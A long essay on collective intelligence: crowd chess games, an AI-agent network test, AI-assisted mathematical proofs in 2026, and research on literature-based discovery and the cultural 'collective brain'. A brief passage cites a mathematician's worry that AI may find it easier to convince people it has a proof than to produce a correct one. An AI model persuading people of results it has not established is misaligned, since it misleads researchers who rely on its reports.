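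The voters were also unreliable when they voted without discussion. On the fifth move, an early surge favoured a bishop move that would have lost a piece. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* credits "a massive team discussion effort" with reversing the vote, and the better move won by only 700 votes. Under the general rules players can't change their vote, so the discussion must have worked mainly on people who hadn't voted yet. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters judge independently, but this crowd was heading for a blunder when it did so, and avoided it because people influenced one another.

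The discussion failed against Rozman. The coaches recommended a quiet queen move on move 15, and the crowd soon pushed a pawn that gave Rozman's knight an excellent square. One of the coaches, Dane Mattson, told TarjeiJS in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that voters had caught "capturing fever" and nobody in the discussion could talk them out of it. The coaches won one important vote by a margin of 17, but the crowd then fell into a trap.

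The crowd that faced Viswanathan Anand had a similar weakness. Green notes in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that the crowd played the first new move of the game, and that it was a good one. A few moves later, the crowd took a pawn with its queen. The English grandmaster McShane (2024) explains in *End of The World* that the capture was attractive because it won a pawn, defended another and attacked a third. But it let Anand begin a crushing attack on the crowd's king, and two other moves would have been stronger. Most voters presumably saw the three advantages and looked no further.

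The 1999 crowd played the best chess of the four, and Kasparov said he had never put so much work into a game. The crowd was also the best organised. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, kept a single tree of analysis and added other people's suggestions and refutations to it every day. Grandmasters began sending her their ideas too. The voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the advice of the other three analysts.

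On move 54, with the game still level, Krush recommended a pawn move that allowed Kasparov a forced win. Another analyst, Étienne Bacrot, had publicly recommended a queen move that would have drawn. The crowd voted for Krush's move because she had usually been right, which was a sensible reason to trust her even though the move lost the game.

Chollet's essay argues that intelligence lies mostly in civilisation and not in the brain. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky concludes from Kasparov's win that "humans often just don't agglomerate very efficiently." One brain beat thousands of times as much brain matter, he writes, presumably because speech is too slow to join brains together well.

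The game supports that conclusion only up to a point. Kasparov did not play entirely alone, because he sometimes consulted two grandmasters and he read the crowd's discussion board during the game. The crowd also used chess programs. It certainly wasn't thousands of times better than one player, but a team made up mostly of amateurs held the best player in the world level for 53 moves. Nobody knows whether the crowd passed the best-member test by playing better than its own best member, because none of the grandmasters who helped it played Kasparov alone from the same position.

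### Two million agents and hardly any replies

The AI agents on MoltBook lack the board and deadline that chess crowds have, and the Superminds Test shows where their network broke down.

For the hardest part, Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult problems in many subjects. Nobody commented on 98.4% of them. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer to three questions, or 0.14%. Two of the models that run many of the agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 7.0% and 15.7% right on their own.

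Thirty-five questions did attract comments. In four of those threads at least one comment was right, but only three threads settled on the right answer. Most comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many just praised the question. To see whether the discussion helped, Li and colleagues also showed nine models the comments that didn't give an answer. GPT-5.1 improved by 8.6 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11.4 points worse.

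The second part used school arithmetic. For example, one account might post a question about how many points a basketball player had scored in four years, while other accounts gave the number of games a year and the points per game in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from the network's own agents. Agents tried to solve a problem in 12 replies and were right in 11, so they could evidently combine scattered information but hardly ever did.

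In the easiest part, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 threads, 35 got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies in total. Six of these continued the count correctly, and most of the others were off-topic or spam.

In principle, having many agents should have helped a lot. If each agent had an independent 15.7% chance of answering a hard question, 20 of them would have a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. But many of the agents run on the same few models, so they probably tend to fail on the same questions. If a model always misses a particular question, running two million agents on that model won't help.

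The test is weak evidence about what a well-organised society of agents could do, because nobody had asked MoltBook's agents to solve anything. People might not give many good answers either if a hard problem were posted somewhere they didn't expect to work on one. But MoltBook is a clear case of a very large population with capable members and almost no collective ability. Human civilisation avoids this partly by paying people to read each other's work.

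### One system against everybody

The chess crowds and MoltBook's agents failed against single opponents, but none of them was civilisation. Chollet's claim that no AI could build a better one by itself compares a single system with the whole of it. Yudkowsky replies that this claim seems to rely on a general rule:

If civilisation works hard on any problem, no single system can get much further on it alone than civilisation does.

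A single exception refutes a rule about every problem. Yudkowsky points out that there has been one since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, a game people had studied for centuries. Someone could still defend a narrower rule that covers building AI but not playing chess. Yudkowsky asks what that rule is and why anybody should believe it.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google's AI company DeepMind published in 2017. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years, in a huge stock of recorded games and in the teaching of one master by another. The original AlphaGo started from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and learned like this:

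1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search program follows those moves several turns ahead, which usually leads to a better choice than the network's first suggestion.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search chose and predicts who actually won.
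5. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaGo Zero's first games were nearly random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Yudkowsky notes that not even the mathematician John von Neumann could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players.

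He doesn't accept that Go is a special case just because it is a game. He argues that civilisation also taught itself, by "a certain sort of self-play; we didn't learn from aliens." If a program can surpass everything people know about Go, he sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't surpass what they know about reasoning or science.

But a fairly obvious candidate for the narrower rule is that a single system can outdo civilisation only where it can test its own ideas quickly and cheaply. A Go program can take a fraction of a second to try out an idea and find out for certain whether it won, while a medical researcher has to wait to see how patients respond. Yudkowsky agrees that a system needs some experience of the world, but says nobody has shown it needs a lot. That is fair, though AlphaGo Zero doesn't show that a little is enough.

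Chollet's rule about single systems also depends on what "by itself" means. AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge of how to play Go well, but DeepMind's engineers designed it, and other people made its chips and generated its electricity. Chollet could reasonably say that civilisation beat the Go masters by building a better player. His rule would then be hard to refute, but only because no system that people build could count as acting alone.

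### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the narrower rule because computers can check proofs quickly and civilisation has long taken the subject seriously. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

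The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It concerns prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a condition that keeps the true count very close to that estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, says that mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, in recent years with a $1 million prize on offer.

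Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed.

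At 100 lines a day, one person would need about 700 working years to write 17 million lines of such code. A team of 700 could do it in a year, and particle physicists have organised experiments on a comparable scale. So mathematicians had probably been held back by not knowing what to write rather than by the amount of work.

This is strong evidence against the general rule, though the Riemann proof is not a perfect exception, because the model didn't produce it alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work. Together they outdid everyone else. The local smoothing proof is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

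Those who see civilisation as a superintelligence can answer that these models learned from what people wrote. Claude learned number theory from work that number theorists published over centuries, and it could check the proof because other people had built Lean. On this view, the model is a very capable new part of civilisation, and the proofs are civilisation's latest achievements.

This seems right about credit, but it doesn't show that the models can't go beyond what people could have done. Riemann also learned mathematics from other people's books, and nobody concludes that he could do only what those people could. Alpöge's colleagues elsewhere had the same literature and many of the same tools, and the model was the main thing that had changed.

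The answer also changes what "civilisation" means. If it means people working together without AI, then AI has gone further than civilisation on a few very hard problems, although proving a few theorems is far from outperforming it in nearly all fields. If it includes every AI that people build and train, no such AI can outdo it, for the same reason that humanity could not vastly outperform itself under Bostrom's definition. Under the second meaning, civilisation becomes more impressive whenever a laboratory releases a better model, but that improvement doesn't measure how well people think together.

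Nobody has read the Riemann proof. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years. The proof may still contain a short idea that a good mathematician could follow, in which case it is long but not beyond human thought. For now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true much as Hardwig's mayor knows that the bridge is safe, except that the mayor could ask the engineer to explain.

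## How much knowledge goes unused between disciplines

Nobody has read the Riemann proof, but much shorter work can go unused too. Sometimes the people who need a result never open the journal it appeared in, or two results together imply a third but nobody has read both. The argument from specialisation depends on how often this happens and how much people lose when it does.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

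In people with Raynaud's disease, cold can stop blood flow to the fingers. In the mid-1980s, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago worked out a possible treatment by reading. He was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on Raynaud's disease. According to the first group, fish oil causes certain changes in the blood, and according to the second, similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. For example, a fatty acid in fish oil makes blood less viscous, and doctors had reported abnormally viscous blood in people with Raynaud's. Anyone who read both groups could have guessed that fish oil might help, but Swanson found no sign that anybody had published the guess before he did in 1986.

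The 25 articles and the 34 form 850 possible pairs, and in virtually none of them did one article cite the other. Other authors hadn't cited the two groups together either. A doctor who started with a paper on Raynaud's and followed its references would probably never have reached the articles on fish oil.

Swanson and Smalheiser, in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, turned this into a general method:

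1. One set of articles reports that A affects B.
2. Another set reports that B affects C.
3. So A may affect C, and somebody should test whether it does.

Here A is fish oil, B is the viscosity of blood and C is Raynaud's disease. The two literatures have to be complementary, meaning that together they suggest something neither suggests alone. They also have to be noninteractive, meaning that they don't cite each other and nobody cites them together. The second condition is only a clue that people have missed the link, since someone may have thought of it without writing it down.

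The inference is also weak. Coffee makes drivers more alert, and alert drivers crash less, but coffee may not reduce crashes if it also leads people to set off at midnight instead of going to bed. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that the method doesn't prove a link between A and C, but it gives researchers a possible one to investigate.

Researchers at Albany Medical College did test fish oil, and Swanson presented their trial as support for his approach in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time had risen from about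 31 minutes to about 46.

The benefit appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. Among patients with that form, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil and one of the nine on olive oil. These numbers are small. If the capsules made no difference and those six patients would have stopped reacting anyway, chance alone would put at least five of them in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time.

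Later evidence hasn't settled whether essential fatty acids help people with Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covered three trials of them and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement. But most of the trials in the review were old and of poor quality, so the best-known success of Swanson's method is a plausible idea that doctors have never tested properly.

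It isn't clear how much difference Swanson made, either. His letter doesn't say that the Albany researchers got the idea from him. If they thought of it themselves, they connected the two literatures without his help, at most about two years after he did.

### Magnesium, migraine and an article nobody cited

In 1988 Swanson published a second case, with eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One of them involved "spreading depression", a disturbance that moves across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit it, and it may play a part in migraine. By 1996 more than a dozen groups had reported low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took more of it. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) concludes from several kinds of study, including placebo-controlled trials, that supplements help.

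The link between magnesium and migraine held up better than the fish oil one, but it wasn't new. Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, describes a 1973 article in German by a doctor called Vosgerau, who had stopped migraine attacks in ten patients with magnesium injections. Only two articles cited it in the next 15 years, but 14 did in the ten years after Swanson discussed it. Together with two other early papers on magnesium and migraine that he had discussed, it went from two citations to 57. Of the 57 citing articles, 55 also cited Swanson, so their authors probably found the older work through him.

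Swanson suspected that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody could explain why magnesium should work. If so, they were being fairly sensible, since ten recoveries after an unexplained injection are weak evidence, and a busy neurologist reads about many treatments that turn out not to work. Much of the delay would then have come from ordinary caution, which even someone who had read every journal might have shared.

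Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, mentions that Swanson himself suffered from both Raynaud's and migraine, and wonders how much this contributed to his success. It may have contributed a lot, since few people other than a patient who is also an information scientist have a good reason to read two unrelated medical literatures closely.

### Too many pairs

If there are k fields, the number of ways to pair them is

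k(k − 1)/2

and the number of groups of three grows faster still.

| Fields | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,455,100 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 35,820,200 |

Swanson and Smalheiser argue that specialties split when they get too large to follow, so as science grows, the number of specialties increases but their size stays about the same. If the numbers of fields and researchers both double, there are about four times as many pairs of fields, or twice as many per researcher. Fields are also a crude unit for counting possible connections. In 2002, the index of the medical database Medline listed 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances, enough to form over 300 million questions like "does this substance affect this disease?"

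Nearly all of these questions are pointless, and the difficulty is finding the few that aren't. Computers can do the first step. In *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, Gordon and Dumais describe how counting the words in 560 papers on Raynaud's leads a researcher to "blood" and then to "blood viscosity". But many things affect blood. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible partners for Raynaud's by the number of intermediate links, fish oil came 1,025th, so a laboratory that investigated one suggestion a week would have taken nearly 20 years to reach it. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. A more elaborate measure ranked both even lower.

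The results have been modest. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who all work on such methods, count roughly 25 published hypotheses from the main research groups and a few others. Experiments have confirmed some of them. By October 2021 there were 1,928 publications about the method, or about 77 for every hypothesis. Medical researchers make little use of the software. Smalheiser and colleagues say that safe suggestions tend to be obvious (if one steroid helps patients, a similar one may help too), while surprising ones are less likely to be true.

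It is hard to tell whether literature-based discovery software is improving. Designers often test a system by checking whether it can find an old discovery in the papers that came before it. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* warns that only a handful of suitable discoveries exist, so a designer may end up with a system that is very good at finding those, such as the fish oil discovery, but not much else.

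A low yield could mean that little valuable knowledge lies unused, or that people have searched for it badly. In an unfinished experiment described in his 2011 paper, Swanson picked disease and substance terms at random, dropped those that made poor searches, and looked up 846 combinations in the medical literature of 1965 to 1987. Only 57 had any articles. Five were neglected, which he defined as having five or fewer articles, at least one of them with five or fewer citations by 1988.

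That rate implies about half a million neglected combinations across all the diseases and substances in the index, after allowing for the terms Swanson dropped. The estimate is very rough because it rests on five cases, and many neglected articles are neglected for good reason. It also leaves out links that nobody had written about, such as the one between fish oil and Raynaud's before 1986. Some of the other 789 combinations, for which Swanson's searches found no articles, could be links of this kind.

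### Who cites whom

Measurements of citation cover far more of science, though less finely. In *Is Science Becoming More Interdisciplinary?* (2009), Alan Porter and Ismael Rafols studied six fields, including mathematics and neuroscience, from 1975 to 2005. The number of disciplines that an average article cited grew by about 50%. They also used a score that takes account of how far apart the disciplines are:

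integration = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article's references that go to discipline i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between disciplines i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The sum runs over all combinations of i and j. If half the references in an engineer's article are to electrical engineering and half are to telecommunications, with a similarity of 0.9, the article scores 0.05. If the second half were to an unrelated part of medicine, it would score 0.5.

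On this measure, most of the six fields rose by only about 5% in 30 years. Authors were citing more disciplines, but mainly ones close to their own, so isolation was shrinking slowly. Campbell might have been fairly content with this pattern, since he wanted specialties to overlap like fish scales.

Citation between whole disciplines can be frequent even when particular connections are missing. Research on fish oil and research on Raynaud's both belong to medicine, and a map of science with a few hundred fields would put them close together or in the same place. Citation counts also leave out work that authors would have used if they had known about it.

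*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), by Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones, examined whether papers that make unusual connections are cited more. The researchers analysed 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often other papers cited the two together with how often this would happen by chance. The papers most likely to become highly cited combined mostly very ordinary pairs with a few very unusual ones. About 9% of such papers reached the top 5% for citations, nearly twice the average rate. Teams were more likely than single authors to add the unusual pairs.

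This fits the idea that researchers make too few distant connections, but doesn't prove it. Able teams may try more unusual combinations and also attract more readers whatever they combine. Unusual combinations that fail may also never be published, so the published ones would make the approach look more successful than it is.

### Points one unit apart

A recent example of a missed connection comes from geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has a neighbour to its right and another above it.

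Erdős did better by keeping the grid but choosing a different distance. From any point in the grid, the point three steps across and four up is exactly 5 away, and so is the point five steps straight across. There are 12 such points, so a large grid of n points contains about 6n pairs at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts all those pairs one unit apart.

| Distance in the grid | Points at that distance | Pairs in a large grid |
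|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 12 | 6n |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 36 | 18n |
| 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 | 108 | 54n |

Each new prime number triples the number of pairs, but it makes the distance 13 times longer, then 17 times, then 29 times. The grid has to grow to match, so every tripling costs more than the last. For n points, Erdős's method gives about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows too, extremely slowly, and the exponent sinks back towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

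On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The new arrangements give at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014. The gain appears only when n is enormous. If C were 1, Erdős's exponent would stay above 1.014 until n had more than 10³⁰ digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and Erdős's exponent eventually falls below 1.014.

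The proof starts from why 5, 13 and 17 are useful. One can treat a point a steps across and b steps up as a single number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Each prime that splits like this gives a choice between two factors, and different choices lead to different points at the same distance. The number 7 doesn't split, so it doesn't help.

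Erdős added more primes within this number system. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, explains that the model instead kept the primes and changed the number system. In some larger systems, a single prime, such as 101, splits into many pairs of factors. With f pairs there are at least 2^f combinations, so doubling the number of pairs squares the number of combinations without requiring a larger prime.

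This can fail because factorisation in larger systems is often not unique, and then many of the combinations don't correspond to an actual number. The numbers may also spread out, so that fewer fit into a given space. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of ever larger systems in which the spreading stays limited and the chosen prime keeps splitting completely.

Number theorists already knew how to build such a series, which they call an infinite class field tower. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had published the main theorem in 1964. It concerns the group of symmetries of the whole tower, which one can describe by a set of basic moves, called generators, and a set of rules, called relations, that say which sequences of moves cancel out. If there are d generators and r relations, a group of the relevant kind must be infinite whenever

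r ≤ d²/4

Alon and colleagues work through an example with five generators and at most six relations. Since 6 is less than 6.25, the tower goes on forever.

The numbers in each system form a regular grid in a space with many dimensions. The last step flattens part of this grid onto the plane, and the construction keeps the chosen pairs exactly one unit apart.

Hendrik Lenstra had already used these towers outside number theory, to design codes in 1986, and others soon used them to pack spheres tightly in many dimensions. A counting argument similar to another step of the proof appeared in 2007. So nearly all the parts of the proof had been in print for about 20 years, and the most exotic one for about 60.

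### Why people missed it

OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them wrote about it. Their comments partly support the argument from specialisation, because they suggest that the people who cared about the problem were largely not the people who had the tools for it. Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. But Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who know the number theory, had never come across the problem, and Daniel Litt knew little more than its statement.

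Jacob Tsimerman had both, so he doesn't fit this explanation. He had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture with number systems like these. He considered letting their size grow without limit, but found that approach "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out.

Sawin explains why the idea looked unpromising. If you replace Erdős's number system with any one larger system and repeat his method, you get exactly his result. A mathematician might try one or two larger systems, see no improvement, and reasonably give up. The result improves only if the systems keep growing while the primes stay small.

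Most people weren't looking for a counterexample anyway. Erdős believed his conjecture, and Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Thomas Bloom lists four things that had to be true of a good mathematician who found the construction:

- They spent significant time on the problem.
- They seriously tried to disprove the conjecture.
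- They believed that other number systems were worth a long look.
- They knew enough about class field towers to see that existing theory would finish the job.

If each of these conditions held for one good mathematician in 20, independently of the others, only one in 160,000 would meet all four. The one in 20 is invented, but the calculation shows how a result can stay hidden even though no single condition is very unusual. Only the last condition is directly about knowing another field.

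Wood makes the strongest claim about what was lost through specialisation. She believes that if somebody had assembled a group with this expertise a month earlier, and they had spent as long looking for a counterexample as they did studying the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her claim can't be checked, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

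If Wood is right, civilisation had the knowledge and the people, and needed only a very short message to bring them together. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. His hints here are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. Sawin supplied a third, to try larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Anybody could say all three in under a minute, although Sawin doubts that the hints would have reduced the rest to an exercise. Somebody only had to know what to say and to whom, so the slow rate at which people exchange information was no obstacle.

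### From single cases to a share

These cases show that people miss particular connections, including valuable ones. Nobody can calculate from them what share of useful knowledge goes unused, because the total number of useful connections is unknown.

The unit distance problem could support either a high or a low estimate of how much knowledge goes unused between disciplines. It was famous, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer, so if a connection could go unnoticed there, many more have probably gone unnoticed in questions that attract less attention. But Litt says that it has historically been rather rare for a short, clever argument to settle a well-known problem, and that in his own area such problems usually require new theory. He suspects that mathematicians are about to find quite a few more exceptions, and he thinks the pressure to specialise may "have cost us some high-quality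 science".

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might work here. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ worthwhile connections, and m of these are the same, the total number is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two searches found 40 and 30 connections, with six in common, the estimated total would be about 200. If both searches drew on the same journals and favoured the same popular subjects, they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. Agreeing on which connections are worthwhile is harder, and for a medical idea it can take a clinical trial.

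### Models that have read every field

Most large language models learn from text in nearly every discipline, so they seem well placed to make these connections. Their first well-known success with Erdős's problems was embarrassing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the announcement.

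The claim deserved mockery as a statement about mathematical ability, but the finds are evidence of unused knowledge. Mathematicians had already answered ten questions on the list, and even the person who keeps it hadn't heard. Much as with Vosgerau's injections, the answers hadn't reached the people who were asking, and nobody needed to combine anything to get them.

The unit distance proof, seven months later, went further because nobody had published the answer. OpenAI says it came from a general-purpose model that the company was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Shankar read the model's working and found that most of it was spent looking for a counterexample, using ideas from many areas of mathematics. Bloom credits the model's superhuman patience as well as its familiarity with a vast array of techniques. Patience may have mattered at least as much, since Tsimerman also knew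 the relevant techniques but had other things to do.

Litt observes that the best autonomous mathematics by AI has come from running models through lists of problems, whereas a mathematician chooses a few and tries to understand them deeply. Models could work through pairs of fields in the same way. At one hour per pair, a hundred copies of a model could consider all 44,850 pairs of 300 fields in less than three weeks.

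A model searching the literature would still need to know what to look for. Erdős had written his question down, and experts could check the answer. Nobody had written down the question about fish oil, and checking it means giving patients capsules and waiting. If a model went through Medline's 300 million combinations and recommended testing only one in ten thousand, doctors would have 30,000 trials to run.

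Success stories also leave out the mistakes that models make. Wood points out that the proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed to have one and been wrong. She thinks that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The proofs that followed later in 2026 make it hard to dismiss the successes as luck, but a doctor can't use them to decide which of 30,000 suggestions to believe.

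A model that has read every field can still fail to use everything it has read. The model's proof needed several primes to split at once, and it had to balance their number against the spreading of the number systems. It used only a weak version of an argument that three mathematicians had published in 2021, and the full version would have made this balancing unnecessary. Sawin then noticed that a single prime was enough. The model had made a connection that people had missed, and people who knew the number theory then found a simpler way to make it.

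Wood also complains that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. This matters a lot for Swanson's purposes, because someone who read only the paper might not learn which number theorists to read next. The nine mathematicians supplied the missing references here.

People are still specialists after a model has connected their fields. Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, says he lacks the background in number theory to assess the disproof in detail. A geometer can now use the result by trusting the number theorists who checked it. To use the method on another problem, she has to learn the number theory, find a colleague who knows it or ask a model.

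## Whether separate groups help or hinder discovery

All of the geometer's options connect her with number theory. It isn't obvious that civilisation would be cleverer if people made more such connections, though the argument from specialisation depends on this. People who talk to one another share discoveries, but they also come to think alike, and a group that agrees too early may stop looking for something better.

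### The collective brain

In 2016 Joseph Henrich, whose ideas DeLong borrowed, and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna argued that a society works as a "collective brain". They think innovation depends more on how many people learn from one another and how well connected they are than on individual genius. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a society needs a specific innovator "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron". Contact between people, accurate copying and a variety of ideas all help a society to innovate, but people who mix freely and copy well may all end up with the same ideas.

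Henrich had already explained in 2004 why numbers might matter. Suppose that in each generation everybody tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most of them do worse than the original, but a few get lucky and do better. On average, the skill of the best person then changes in each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. If α is 8 and β is 1, a population of 4,000 gains about 0.9 points a generation, while a population of 1,000 loses about 0.5. The break-even point is about 1,700 people.

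Henrich applied this to Tasmania. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and the few thousand people who lived there later gave up several things, including bone tools. He suggested that they were too few to keep up the more difficult skills and had no neighbours to relearn them from.

Other researchers dispute both the facts and the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology, according to which the Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes, which are more complex. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the result depends on the definition of "complex". If a complex tool is one with many interacting parts, roughly as the economist Herbert Simon proposed, population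 size matters much less. They say the available evidence can't show which definition is right.

One island can't settle the question, so researchers have compared many societies. In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied the fishing gear of ten island societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Islands in frequent contact with others tended to have more tools than their populations alone would predict, though ten islands are too few to be sure.

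*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 small-scale societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool they had, and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts in those tools. But better tools also feed more people, so some of the populations may be larger because of their technology. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that several studies have contradicted the link between population size and technology, which may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

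Experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the experimenter chooses the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups improved their designs more often and were less likely to forget how to make the net.

Adding people doesn't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people built paper planes after seeing earlier participants' planes. When each person saw one earlier plane, the planes flew further over successive "generations". When each person saw two or four, the planes didn't improve, perhaps because people couldn't remember enough about each one to copy the best. The people who saw one plane also did no better than people who practised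 alone.

A later experiment in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with individuals who had as much time as all the group's members combined. The 570 participants made virtual totem poles, for which they first had to invent tools such as axes. Larger groups scored higher. But people who worked alone for 25 minutes on each of four days easily beat groups of four whose members worked for 25 minutes each, whether the four worked at the same time or one after another.

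People who worked at the same time repeated one another's efforts. In pairs, 45% of the combinations people tried were new to the group, compared with 34% in groups of four. People who worked one after another faced a small version of the burden of knowledge, because they had to rebuild what their predecessors had made before they could add anything. After three rounds, rebuilding took them 8.7 of their 25 minutes, compared with 3.2 minutes for people returning to their own work.

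Derex and colleagues don't think the comparison is quite fair, since the lone workers had four times as much practice. The comparison also matters little for civilisation, because no one can live long enough to do the thinking of a billion people. That work has to be shared among many people, and the important question is how to arrange them.

### How a group can agree too soon

Imagine six walkers looking for the highest point in foggy country. Each has an altimeter and a radio. If there is only one hill, they should report their heights constantly, so that everyone can join whoever is highest. If there are many hills, constant reporting can go wrong:

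1. The walkers start in different places and climb whatever slope they are on.
2. One of them happens to be on a steep but fairly low hill, and so gets high first.
3. The others hear a height greater than their own and walk over to that hill.
4. All six now search the same hill and soon reach the top.
5. Anybody who sets off for another hill has to go down first, sees the altimeter falling and comes back.

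If walkers looking for the highest hill couldn't radio each other for the first hour, some would probably climb higher hills than if they had been in contact from the start. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) summarises experiments consistent with this. Densely connected groups did best when a problem had one peak, while groups with fewer connections did better when it had many.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had shown the same thing by simulation in 2007. Each simulated person looked at their neighbours' solutions to a complicated problem and copied the best one if it beat their own. Otherwise they tried a small change to their own. Groups in which everybody could see everybody else improved faster at first, but groups in which people could see only a few neighbours ended up with better solutions.

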